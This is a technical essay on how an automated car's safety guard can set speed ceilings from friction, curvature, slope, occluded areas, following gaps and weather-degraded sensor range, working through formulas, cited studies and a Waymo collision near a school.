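A car on a curve has a second ceiling, the speed at which its tyres start to slide sideways. For a flat curve of radius *R*, this is

*v* = √(*μgR*)

or about 71 km/h when *μ* is 0.4 and *R* is 100 m. But a car cornering at that speed has no grip left for braking, because the tyres have to share their grip between the two. If it takes the same curve at 60 km/h, it can still use 71% of its normal braking. The general relation is

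braking available = √((*μg*)² − (*v*²/*R*)²)

Yang and colleagues build this shared limit into their controller, which also slows the car before a bend if cornering would use more than a set fraction of the available grip. They tested it on snow in the simulator, with no vehicle ahead. A version with its limits fixed for a dry road completed 6 of 18 runs, succeeding only at the lowest of the three speeds on each map and sliding out of its lane at the others. The version that adapted to the snow completed all 18, at an average of 44 km/h. The controller's friction value matched the simulator's snow, so the test shows how much an accurate value helps, but not whether a car on a real road could obtain one.

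Slopes change the braking rate directly. On a downhill slope at angle *θ*, it becomes

*a* = *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*)

With 50 m of clear road ahead, a 6% descent lowers the speed ceiling from 59 to 55 km/h on a wet road, but from 32 to 21 km/h on ice. On a 10% descent with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the braking rate is zero and the car could not stop, so the guard has to act before the car starts down the hill.

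In standing water, the friction coefficient depends on speed. Above a certain speed, the tyres can no longer push the water aside and begin to ride on top of it. This aquaplaning leaves the car with almost no braking or steering. Koopman and colleagues list it among the conditions that can upset a stopping calculation, but give no speed for it. A rule of thumb from NASA's 1960s research on aircraft tyres puts the onset, in km/h, at about 6.35 times the square root of the tyre pressure in kilopascals, which is 94 km/h for a car tyre at 220 kPa. The rule is only a rough guide for cars and applies where the water is deeper than the tread, which happens sooner with worn tyres. The stopping formula does not include aquaplaning and gives a limit of 129 km/h on a wet road with 200 m clear. Engineers therefore need a separate speed cap wherever water may collect, set some way below the expected onset.

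A guard normally applies the lowest of its speed ceilings, but it cannot calculate them all separately. Suppose a wet road has a friction coefficient of 0.4, a posted limit of 80 km/h, a curve with a 100 m radius and a 6% descent, and the car's sensors can detect obstacles up to 50 m ahead.

| Ceiling | km/h |
|---|---|
| Aquaplaning, without a margin | 94 |
| Posted limit | 80 |
| Cornering alone | 71 |
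| Stopping on a straight, level road | 59 |
| Stopping on the slope | 55 |
| Stopping in the curve | 54 |
| Stopping in the curve on the slope | 51 |

A guard that compared only the cornering limit and the ordinary stopping limit would allow 59 km/h, which is too fast. The figures for stopping in the curve are slightly cautious because they are calculated with the braking rate held at its initial value, but a car can brake harder as it slows. Accounting for this raises the ceiling on the level curve from 54 to 57 km/h, which is still below both the cornering limit and the ordinary stopping limit.

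### Hidden areas

Better sensors cannot extend the clear distance past the top of a hill or through a parked van. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching a crest at about 54 km/h. With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needed 25.5 m to stop, but near the crest only 15 m of road was visible. The stopping formula gives a maximum speed of 41 km/h for that distance.

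They compared three versions of the planner. The first accounted only for visible obstacles and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. The second had a safety filter that also accounted for hidden vehicles. The filter left the car's speed unchanged for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The third version slowed the car before the crest, so it never needed emergency braking and could still stop if a vehicle appeared.

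A guard that calculates a ceiling only for the car's present position would behave like the filter. The guard should also calculate ceilings for points further along the road and start slowing the car early. Slowing gently from 54 to 41 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 24 m. This works for a crest or bend that is on the map. In the simulation, the planner had data on the shape of the road and detected everything in its line of sight.

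Parked cars are more difficult because a person can step out beside the car as well as far ahead of it. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car and takes a time *τ* to reach the automated car's path. If the front of the automated car passes that point in less than *τ*, the child cannot run in front of it, though the child could still run into its side. The nearest child for whom the car has to stop is therefore a distance *vτ* ahead. Setting the stopping distance equal to *vτ* gives

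*v* = 2*a*(*τ* − *t*)

A child running at 3 m/s takes one second to cross a 3 m space between the parked cars and the automated car's path. If the car takes half a second to respond, its highest safe speed is 25 km/h on a dry road and 14 km/h on a wet one. If the space is only 1.5 m wide, the highest safe speed is zero in any weather. Moving away from the parked cars can therefore help as much as slowing down, if the road is wide enough. On a narrow street, a car that had to be able to stop for any child who might run out could not move at all. Koopman and colleagues say that treating every parked car as hiding a child would cause permanent gridlock.

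### Following another vehicle in bad weather

When a car follows another vehicle, the safe gap depends on how hard both can brake. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gave a gap of 58 m for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with braking of 4 m/s² for the car behind and 8 m/s² for the one in front. The table shows what happens when poor grip limits the car behind to 2.5 m/s². The response time stays at half a second and the possible acceleration at 2 m/s².

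| Braking of the car in front | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 109 m |
| 5 m/s² | 85 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 23 m |

The last row assumes that the slippery road limits both cars' braking. If the car in front could still brake at 8 m/s², using that row would leave the car behind 86 m too close. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen. In snow, the car in front may brake hard on a track that other tyres have cleared, while the one behind is slightly to one side, on ice. The car in front may also have better tyres or upgraded brakes. Most vehicles cannot brake harder than 1 *g*, but nobody can be sure that this is true of every vehicle on the road.

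The following car's braking ability is also uncertain. Overheated or wet brakes, worn tread and high tyre pressure can all reduce it, and a curve or a downhill slope reduces it further. If engineers assume the worst value for every unknown, the required gap becomes too long to be practical. Koopman and colleagues calculate that a car on ice at 25 m/s could need a gap of 727 m behind a vehicle with exceptional brakes. They remark that other road users are unlikely to tolerate a kilometre's gap on a warm summer day.

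One solution is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs. Each covers a range of conditions, such as dry, flat roads or icy hills, and engineers calculate the worst case only within that range. The proof then holds as long as the car has identified the right region, which is the only uncertainty left. The car can also switch region before conditions change, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

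The ranges have to be narrow to be useful. In their example, a braking rate of 2.5 m/s², or about 0.25 *g*, falls in a band from 0.1 to 0.3 *g*. The guard has to assume the bottom of that band, so the gap behind a car braking at 8 m/s² grows from 109 m to 338 m. Their example also assumes slightly harder acceleration, but this makes little difference. Estimating grip more accurately would therefore help more here than improving the formula.

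Koopman and colleagues also supply the second formula that a car needs when it has better brakes than the vehicle in front, such as a car on winter tyres behind a lorry on worn ones. In that case the two are closest while they are still moving, at the moment when their speeds are equal. If both start at the same speed, the minimum gap is

½(*a* + *b*₂)*ρ*² + (*a* + *b*₂)²*ρ*² / 2(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

where *a* is here the possible acceleration of the car behind, *ρ* is its response time, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the braking rates of the rear and front vehicles. For the earlier case of a car behind a lorry, with rates of 8 and 4 m/s², this gives 1.9 m. Intel, which was testing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in its own fleet with Mobileye, paid for the research, and one of its three authors worked there. That makes their frank account of the framework's limits more convincing.

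In poor visibility, a car should leave more room even when grip is good, because it may be late to detect that the vehicle ahead is braking or may misjudge the distance. Yang and colleagues add a margin for this that grows with speed. On a dry road at 90 km/h, their simulated car kept an average gap of 36 m in clear daylight and 66 m on an unlit night. In another test, the vehicle ahead braked to a stop on a wet road at night. The wider gap let the car brake gently and keep enough grip for steering. When the visibility margin was removed, the car had to brake harder and failed in one of 18 runs, too few failures to show how much the margin helps.

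### A speed-distance curve with fixed braking

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, turn the gap to the vehicle ahead into a speed ceiling. Their guard oversees an adaptive cruise control system and can delay, block or insert commands. The ceiling is

*v* = √(*v*₂² + 2*K*(*d* − *S*))

where *v*₂ is the speed of the vehicle in front, *d* is the gap, *S* is a safety margin of 10 m and *K* is the car's maximum braking rate. They set *K* at 6 m/s², keep the vehicle in front at a steady 50 km/h, and cap the car's speed at 120 km/h. The curve allows 93 km/h at a gap of 50 m and reaches the 120 km/h cap at about 87 m.

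If the vehicle in front keeps moving steadily, the curve is cautious, because it does not count the distance that vehicle covers while the car slows down. The formula would also be safe if the vehicle in front braked to a stop at 6 m/s² and the car responded instantly. But it has no term for response time, or for a vehicle in front that can brake harder than the car behind. If the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the car takes half a second to respond, the car needs a gap of 57 m at 93 km/h but has only 50 m.

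The fixed value of *K* causes a larger error in bad weather. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, neither vehicle can brake at more than about 3.9 m/s². If the vehicle in front stops, the car at 93 km/h needs a gap of 61 m even if it responds instantly. Using the lower braking rate in the formula reduces the speed ceiling at 50 m to 81 km/h, and allowing half a second to respond reduces it to 74 km/h.

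In their test run, Sarwar and colleagues used much more cautious thresholds than the curve requires. The guard began slowing the car at a gap of 70 m and a speed of only 70 km/h, and the gap was still more than 55 m at the end of the run. The test therefore shows that the guard can enforce a limit promptly, with an average delay of under 5 milliseconds per command, but not that the curve is safe at its edge, where a wet road or a braking vehicle would matter most.

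### Always stopping or accepting a slow impact

Nyberg and colleagues want a car to always be able to avoid colliding with any hidden road user who follows the rules. This suits a guard because engineers don't need to estimate how likely it is that someone is there. They can use the car's braking rate and the clear distance to prove that it will stop in time, and the guard's check remains a short formula.

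*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) argues that avoiding every hidden risk in the worst case may be impossible or make a car far too cautious. It proposes keeping the risk from hidden road users within a stated tolerance. This suits a narrow street, where the rule for parked cars gives a maximum speed of zero, but someone has to choose the tolerance and estimate how often people step out.

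Engineers could instead accept an impact below some speed *u*, which changes the ceiling to

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad* + *u*²)

Accepting an impact raises the safe speed very little when the clear distance is long. On a wet road with 50 m clear and a response time of 1 second, allowing an impact at 20 km/h raises the ceiling only from 59 to 61 km/h. A gain of 2 or 3 km/h is hardly worth planning for collisions, so the stopping rule is better on open roads.

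Close to parked cars, accepting a slow impact gains much more. A car at 20 km/h cannot hit a stationary person at more than 20 km/h, however late it brakes. Koopman and colleagues suggest that developers might at first limit vehicles to less than 20 km/h in many situations, because they can stop quickly at that speed and collisions with pedestrians are rarely fatal. *ARAware*, a paper about a warning system for visually impaired people, repeats a general rule that cars cause minor injuries below 25 km/h and fatal ones above 45 km/h. This rule is too rough for setting a limit, especially for children and older people, but it supports a low cap where the car might not be able to stop in time.

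A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows how difficult it is to choose that cap. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a child stepped out from behind an SUV near a primary school, and a Waymo robotaxi braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's defence that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That comparison is about how quickly the car braked and takes its speed before braking as given.

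The US road safety regulator is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which includes the choice of speed. According to the notice from NHTSA (2026), it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Based on the reported figures, if the car had been travelling at 16 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have reached the child at less than 2 mph. A small reduction in speed before braking can therefore reduce the speed of impact by much more. The figures are rounded, and another child might have stepped out closer to the car, so this does not make 16 mph a safe speed for that street.

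Koopman and colleagues would let the speed ceiling depend on such clues. In their example, the expected risk of a child running out is low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and high enough to require a very low speed when a ball rolls into the road. A guard could apply part of this with a map of schools and a clock, but to recognise the ball it would have to rely on the learned perception system it is supposed to check.

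## Measuring the conditions and changing the limit while driving

The stopping formula depends on how far away the car can detect an obstacle and how well its tyres grip the road, both of which can change within seconds. No instrument on the car measures either directly, so the car has to infer them from scattered light, wheel speeds, the look of the road surface and reports from elsewhere, all of which can mislead. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that techniques for measuring a vehicle's current operating conditions are still largely unstandardised. Two cars with the same written limit for heavy rain may therefore start applying it at different rainfall intensities.

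### What a person can see and what the sensors can detect

Meteorologists define visibility by contrast. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing perception in fog, uses the standard definition, which is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. In its densest fog, visibility is 50 m. That figure describes what reaches an eye or a camera after light has crossed the fog once, but a lidar pulse has to cross it twice. If *α* is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly fog removes light, the share of a pulse that survives the trip to a target at distance *R* and back is

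exp(−2*αR*)

With a visibility of 50 m, *α* is about 0.06 per metre, so 5% of the light remains after 50 m and 0.25% after the 100 m round trip. Fog close to the sensor also reflects part of the pulse, and the sensor can mistake this reflection for an object.

The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which a lidar returned no points from beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m. On a dry road, the speed ceiling is 73 km/h for a clear distance of 50 m but 40 km/h for 20 m. If the car depends on such a lidar, a guard that uses the official visibility will allow almost twice the safe speed.

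Other sensors can detect things that a person cannot see. In slides for an industry conference, Ritter (2025) reports that in bad weather only a thermal camera or a gated camera could detect pedestrians about 30 m from the vehicle, while lidar and a conventional camera could not. A gated camera sends out flashes of light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which excludes most of the glare from nearer fog. Radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, far larger than a fog droplet, and passes through fog with little loss. But a radar return may show only that something is there, so a planner that must distinguish people from other objects cannot always use radar's full range.

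The clear distance in the formula therefore has to come from the car's own sensors, and no weather service publishes their range.

### How rain, fog, snow and spray affect the sensors

The most thorough outdoor measurements come from a site run by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) pointed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 m away for just over two years, while instruments around the site recorded the weather. Their paper, *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, analyses a few of those days in detail.

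On a day of heavy rain, the radar signal from one target fell by about 0.157 decibels for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. An extra 20 mm/h roughly halved the returned power. Returned power falls with the fourth power of distance, so halving it shortens the radar's range by only about 16%.

The camera's images lost sharpness in the heavy rain, but at times they were even less sharp during a later shower of under 7 mm/h, because droplets had formed on the window of the camera's housing. On a foggy morning, visibility stayed at about the same low level for hours, but the radar signal kept weakening, which Smith and colleagues attribute to moisture building up on the sensor and the targets. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain, so a speed limit tied only to a rain gauge would have risen while they were still impaired.

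Even at this site, with five instruments counting and sizing raindrops, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 mm/h. A car on a public road will usually have to rely on weather radar, which is coarser and less accurate. Smith and colleagues conclude that a limit based only on weather readings would have to be very conservative at first, and suggest that the vehicle could assess the state of its own sensors instead. Their sensors were stationary, so the results don't include the effects of spray from other vehicles or dirt from the road. The site also had little snow or extreme fog.

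Indoor tests give more control. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes measurements with a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from a radar and a lidar, in artificial rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and in fog with visibility of 20 m or less. Fog reduced the lidar's performance far more than the radar's, while rain affected the radar slightly more. Engineers cannot turn such results directly into thresholds for the road because, as *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports, the nominal rain rate can differ from the rain the nozzles produce, and this difference affects the sensor results.

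*Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a loss of about 30% in lidar recognition distance in rain of 45 mm/h. If a lidar recognises an obstacle at 100 m in dry air, that loss leaves 70 m and lowers the speed ceiling on a wet road from 88 to 71 km/h. The range also depends on how reliably the lidar must detect obstacles. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, the probability that lidar detects a distant object can fall below 50% in heavy rain. A distance at which the lidar misses half the obstacles can't serve as a clear distance, so engineers have to choose a required success rate, such as 99% of approaches, and measure the range at that rate.

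Snow affects lidar most close to the car. For *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions* (2025), Farhani, Rahman and colleagues drove a car fitted with a lidar at 60 km/h through moderate and heavy snowfall. Most of the false returns came from flakes within 10 m of the sensor, and the researchers warn that intense snowfall can act like a barrier. Software can delete the false returns, but it cannot restore the light that the snow has absorbed or scattered further out. The effect on object detection is less certain, because they tested it by adding simulated snow to recordings from a clear day.

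Spray depends on the traffic as well as the weather. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) is a dataset recorded on a wet airstrip, where a test car followed a small car or a large van at various speeds. Spray from the vehicle in front blurred the camera images, the wipers blocked part of the view, and sunlight reflected from the wet surface completely hid the vehicle in some frames. A car can meet spray on a road where the rain stopped ten minutes ago, and the spray can end when the vehicle in front turns off.

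### A lidar that estimates its own range

One way to follow such changes is to measure the fog with the sensor that it obstructs. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, uses the lidar points that other systems throw away as noise:

1. A neural network labels each lidar point as fog or as a real object.
2. The software keeps the fog points between 0.5 and 3 m from the sensor and measures how quickly their brightness fades with distance. Half the slope of the logarithm gives the extinction coefficient *α*.
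3. It takes the median over 11 frames to remove jitter.
4. It divides 3.912 by *α* to get a range in metres.

To test this, Lee used recordings of a car driving towards a stationary car in heavy fog. An object detector first found the stationary car at distances from 27 to 47 m. The physical estimate alone predicted this distance barely better than guessing the average. A regression that combined the estimate with three other measurements, such as the number of fog points, reduced the mean error from roughly 4.7 m for the guess to 1.99 m. The regression has learned parameters and the physical calculation does not, although Lee describes the method as having none.

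The physical calculation also contains a mistake. Lee gives 3.912 as the constant for a contrast of 5%, but the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 3.00, and 3.912 corresponds to a contrast of 2%. In two longer recordings, the method gave a range of 17 to 19 m, which would be about 14 m under the 5% definition. If a guard compares the car's own estimate, based on 2%, with a roadside reading based on 5%, the two will differ by 31% in the same fog. In a separate test with simulated fog, the method also underestimated the density by about 11%, which makes the range too long.

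Lee gives each estimate a 95% interval of about 5 m either way. A cautious guard would use the lower end, so it would treat an estimate of 35 m as 30 m, which lowers the speed ceiling on a wet road from 47 to 43 km/h. The ceiling would need to be lower still for pedestrians, because the tests used a car as the target and recorded its first detection, which is easier to achieve than reliable detection. The tests also cover only heavy fog and one model of lidar.

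### Estimating grip

A braking tyre turns slightly more slowly than the car's speed would require. The difference, as a percentage of the car's speed, is called slip, and a car can calculate it from its wheel-speed sensors if it has a good measurement of its own speed. Slip increases with braking force until the force reaches a peak, beyond which the tyre slides. This peak is lower on a slippery road.

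But tyres behave almost identically on good and bad surfaces until they approach that peak. The table shows the slip at 90 km/h in a standard simplified tyre model with a typical stiffness.

| Braking | Slip at *μ* = 0.8 | Slip at *μ* = 0.4 | Difference in wheel speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, 1 m/s² | 0.35% | 0.37% | 4 mm/s |
| Firm, 3.4 m/s² | 1.4% | 2.0% | 15 cm/s |

In ordinary driving, the car would have to detect a difference in wheel speed of a few millimetres per second, which tyre pressure, temperature and wear can easily hide. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) notes that, because of such factors, researchers dispute whether tyre stiffness is clearly related to grip at all. It also treats as an open question whether data from steady cruising can reliably reveal the state of the surface. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction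 Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* adds that estimates based on the slope of the slip-force curve are noisy, and that on some surfaces the slope can indicate the wrong friction coefficient.

Gentle braking can establish a lower bound on friction. If a car slows at 1 m/s² without sliding, the friction coefficient is at least 0.1. Showing that it is at least 0.4 would require braking at 3.9 m/s², which passengers and following drivers would dislike as a routine test. An empty vehicle on a clear road could occasionally brake this hard, but the result would apply only to that stretch of road.

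A camera can examine the road surface before the tyres reach it, without any braking. *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, describes a system that classified the road's texture from images and used the result to guide an estimate from wheel motion. In tests on an electric vehicle, the combined estimate settled in about half a second, while the estimate from wheel motion alone settled slowly when the tyres were not working hard. This settling time does not show how close the estimate is to the true value. Changes in lighting affect cameras, and a thin layer of clear ice can look like wet asphalt.

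Roadside weather stations can measure surface temperature and moisture accurately, but only at one spot, and a shaded bend or a bridge a kilometre away may be colder. Reports from other vehicles cover more of the road. A report that an earlier car's wheels slid on a bend is good evidence of low grip, but a report of no sliding is weak evidence of high grip, because the earlier car may have braked gently or had better tyres. A guard can let both sources lower the grip estimate but never raise it.

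### The cost of overestimating grip

Suppose the guard calculates the speed limit from a friction coefficient of 0.4, a sight distance of 100 m and a response time of 1 second. The limit is 88 km/h. If the true coefficient is 0.2 and an obstacle appears 100 m ahead, a car travelling at the limit covers 24 m before it brakes and can only slow to 62 km/h in the remaining 76 m.

The general result is simple. At the ceiling, the distance left after the response time is exactly the braking distance for the assumed coefficient *μ*₀. If the true coefficient *μ* is lower, the car reaches the obstacle at

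*u* = *v*√(1 − *μ*/*μ*₀)

The square root makes small errors surprisingly costly.

| True coefficient, when the guard assumes 0.4 | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 20 km/h |
| 0.36 | 28 km/h |
| 0.3 | 44 km/h |
| 0.2 | 62 km/h |
| 0.1 | 76 km/h |

An error of 10% therefore leaves the car with almost a third of its original speed. If the error is in the other direction, and the guard uses 0.2 on a road where the true value is 0.4, the car drives at 65 km/h instead of 88 and takes about two and a half minutes longer over 10 km.

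This difference in cost determines which value the guard should use. Suppose that overestimating grip by a given amount is *k* times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount, and let *p* be the probability that the true coefficient is below the value in use. Raising that value by a small step makes matters worse with probability *p*, at a cost of *k*, and better with probability 1 − *p*, for a gain of 1. The step is worthwhile only while *kp* is less than 1 − *p*, so the best value is the one at which

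*p* = 1/(1 + *k*)

If an overestimate is 99 times as bad as an underestimate, the guard should use a value that the true coefficient falls below only 1% of the time. The best guess, which would be too high about half the time, is the right choice only if the two errors are equally bad.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, that 1% value is the estimate minus 2.33 standard deviations. With an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the guard should use 0.17, which lowers the ceiling for 100 m from 88 to 60 km/h. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 raises the value to 0.28 and the ceiling to 75 km/h on the same road.

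A normal distribution describes friction poorly on a road with patches of ice, where the coefficient is 0.4 in most places, 0.1 in a few and seldom anything between. A speed limit based on a lower estimate of 0.28 would be too high for the ice. When the temperature is near freezing and the road may be wet, the guard should use the value for ice unless there is good evidence that the road has none.

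### When to lower the limit and when to raise it

Measurements fluctuate, and a guard that followed every reading would keep speeding the car up and slowing it down. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) call this problem "flip-flopping" when it occurs at the edge of the ODD. They suggest that a system that has crossed the boundary might treat itself as outside for a minimum period, and that it may need hysteresis biased towards early detection. Hysteresis means that the threshold for returning to a state differs from the threshold for leaving it.

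The same approach works for a speed limit with several tiers. Suppose a car on a wet road has tiers of 80, 60, 40 and 20 km/h. With a coefficient of 0.4 and a response time of 1 second, these need clear distances of 86, 53, 27 and 10 m. The guard then follows five steps:

1. In each cycle, take the cautious lower estimates of detection range and grip, and find the highest tier they allow.
2. If that tier is lower than the one in force, switch to it at once.
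3. If it is higher, wait. Move up one tier only after the range has exceeded the higher tier's requirement by 20% for a full minute. If any reading falls short, restart the minute.
4. If a reading is missing or too old, use the lowest tier.
5. If even the lowest tier is too fast, or the limit falls below a floor set for that road, leave service and stop in a safe place.

The 20% margin and the one-minute wait are examples, and engineers would choose the actual values from recorded weather. The table shows how the steps work when only the detection range changes.

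| Time | Cautious detection range | Tier this reading allows | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 110 m | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 10 s | 80 m | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 20 s | 90 m | 80 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 30 s | 84 m | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 40 s | 106 m | 80 km/h | 60 km/h, and the minute starts |
| 100 s | 108 m, and above 103 m since 40 s | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 150 s | No reading | None | 20 km/h |

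A guard that followed each reading would have changed the limit four times in the first 40 seconds. The five steps change it once in that time, and the one-minute wait delays the car by 15 seconds. The wait also allows for sensors that stay wet after the rain stops, though a minute may be too short.

In step 4, a single lost message should not make a car on a motorway slow from 80 to 20 km/h, so engineers have to define how old a reading can be before the guard stops using it. Until then, the guard can keep using the reading but lower it steadily, at the fastest rate at which conditions could plausibly worsen.

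### Driving into a fog bank

A car takes time to slow down even when its limit drops immediately. For example, a car driving at 110 km/h on a dry motorway at night enters a fog bank that cuts its detection range to 50 m, and its limit drops to 73 km/h. If the car slows at a comfortable 2 m/s², it takes about 5 seconds and 131 m to reach that speed, and throughout that distance it cannot stop within its detection range. If a stationary vehicle is 50 m ahead when the car enters the fog, the car will hit it at 93 km/h even with full braking.

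Detecting the edge of the fog in advance helps, but it is not enough on its own. At 110 km/h the car needs 98 m to stop. If its sensors could always see 50 m into the fog, a guard that checks only the present clear distance would begin to slow the car 48 m before the edge. The car would then have to brake at about 5.4 m/s² to reach 73 km/h by the edge, with other traffic behind. To slow gently, it has to start braking 131 m before the edge, or 166 m if the road in the fog is wet and the ceiling there is 59 km/h.

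The guard therefore needs a forecast of its own limit. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes using recent readings to predict each condition a short time ahead, then calculating the chance that the car will be outside its ODD at that point. The system gives a standard warning if that chance passes one threshold and a critical warning if it passes a higher one. One suggested model treats each reading as a value that drifts slowly, plus noise. This suits rain that thickens gradually, but not a fog bank with a sharp edge, because the readings show no trend before the car reaches it. The proposal also allows a warning when conditions change unexpectedly, but the car would already be in the fog when that warning came.

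Roadside visibility sensors and reports from vehicles ahead can fill this gap, because they measure the fog before the car reaches it. The main risk is that the information is out of date. If a fog bank drifts along the road at 5 m/s, its edge moves 300 m in a minute, so a car using a minute-old report should start slowing at least 300 m earlier than the reported position would require. A missing report is not evidence of clear air, because most roads have no such sensors.

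Handing control to a person takes even longer. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a human driver may need around 35 seconds to gain stable control of the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 110 km/h, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

### Restricting the domain while driving

A speed limit is one of several restrictions that a car can apply when conditions worsen. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a framework that Colwell and colleagues proposed in 2018. It is based on the "restricted operational domain", the part of the full ODD in which a vehicle can still operate in its current state. Health monitors report on the vehicle's components, a manager uses the reports to determine how far to restrict the domain, and a supervisor selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency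 manoeuvre. For example, if rain has cut the lidar's range by 30%, the manager might exclude unlit roads as well as speeds above 70 km/h.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares Colwell's framework with the micro-ODDs that Koopman and colleagues proposed. The framework lets a vehicle continue its mission with degraded parts, while micro-ODDs adapt its driving to conditions such as icy roads. A speed guard needs both ideas, because bad weather both changes the road and weakens the sensors. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews studies that link ODD monitoring to degraded driving, and concludes that a vehicle's behaviour after a fault should not be treated as a choice between operating and not operating.

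The planner must also receive the lowered limit. Suppose the guard lowers the limit to 70 km/h but the planner still uses 110. The car may pull out to overtake a lorry travelling at 80, and the guard will then keep it too slow to pass, leaving it in the overtaking lane. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* argues that a vehicle needs monitoring within its driving functions as well as a separate supervisory layer. Tactical decisions may take seconds, while critical errors must be corrected much sooner.

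#### Recognising the boundary

All of this depends on the car recognising when it is near the edge of its domain, and the York guidance requires developers to show that the car can do so. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revised the advice on verification, so the advice on boundaries has changed little since 2022. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to consider four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the domain. In each, the car could recognise the boundary too early or too late, report a boundary that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. Testing can only sample a complicated boundary, so simulation and analysis may also be needed.

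Under the guidance, a car that cannot directly measure a quantity in its ODD may use a substitute. In one example, the ODD sets a maximum rainfall, but the car has only the rain sensor that controls its wipers, so it treats the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before rainfall reaches the ODD's maximum. The York team also suggests adding a deliberate margin. For example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a single limit of 12 km/h.

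An ODD boundary does not replace a speed ceiling. To illustrate how conditions combine, Hawkins and colleagues describe a vehicle that may drive in fog only by day, below 60 mph (97 km/h) and with at least 10 m of visibility. They do not recommend those numbers. But a car that can see 10 m on a dry road can stop within that distance only at 24 km/h or less, so a vehicle could drive at four times that speed and still be inside this domain. The guard has to calculate the ceiling separately at every point inside the domain.

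### One camera for the planner and the guard

Faults other than a film of water can also mislead a planner and a guard that share a camera. If the camera's software freezes on an image of a clear road as the car enters fog, the planner detects no obstacle and keeps its speed, while the guard calculates a detection range of, say, 200 m and approves the speed. A few scattered droplets may hide a pedestrian from the planner but leave enough of the image sharp for the guard to rate visibility as good.

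A guard that runs a different program still carries this risk if both programs read the same data. In Lee's design, one network provides both the cleaned-up points for the object detector and the fog points for the range estimate, which Lee presents as an advantage because the second use adds no computation. If that network labels fog as real objects, the detector receives false obstacles and the range estimate loses the points it depends on. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for such shared causes of failure throughout the design process.

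A safer guard would have at least one source that the planner does not use, such as a small instrument that measures scattered light, the wiper sensor or a thermometer. It can also check the camera against a map. If the map shows a road sign 150 m ahead and the camera does not detect it until it is 60 m away, the camera's range is no more than about 60 m, even if the camera's own estimate is higher. Signs are large and reflective, so the range for a pedestrian will be shorter. When its sources give different ranges, the guard should use the shortest, and engineers should record how often this slows the car unnecessarily.

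### The hazards of slowing down

Slowing down can itself cause a crash. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car cannot brake at more than about 1 m/s², so a guard that commands the comfortable 2 m/s² will make it slide. Turning also uses grip. A car taking a bend of 200 m radius at 50 km/h on that surface uses 98% of its grip to turn, which leaves less than 0.2 m/s² for braking. The guard therefore has to limit braking with the same cautious grip estimate that it uses to set the speed limit. Slowing from 60 km/h to 32 km/h at 0.5 m/s² takes about 200 m, so the guard has to start slowing the car before it reaches the ice or the bend.

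Other drivers may not slow down when an automated car does. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 90 km/h on a wet motorway in fog. Its driver can see 50 m, takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 3.9 m/s². If the automated car ahead is doing 59 km/h, the lorry closes about 22 m on it before their speeds match, which is close but safe. If the car has dropped to 20 km/h, the lorry needs 77 m and hits it. With these figures, the lorry driver cannot avoid a collision if the car is travelling below about 37 km/h, even though the car could stop safely for anything in front of it.

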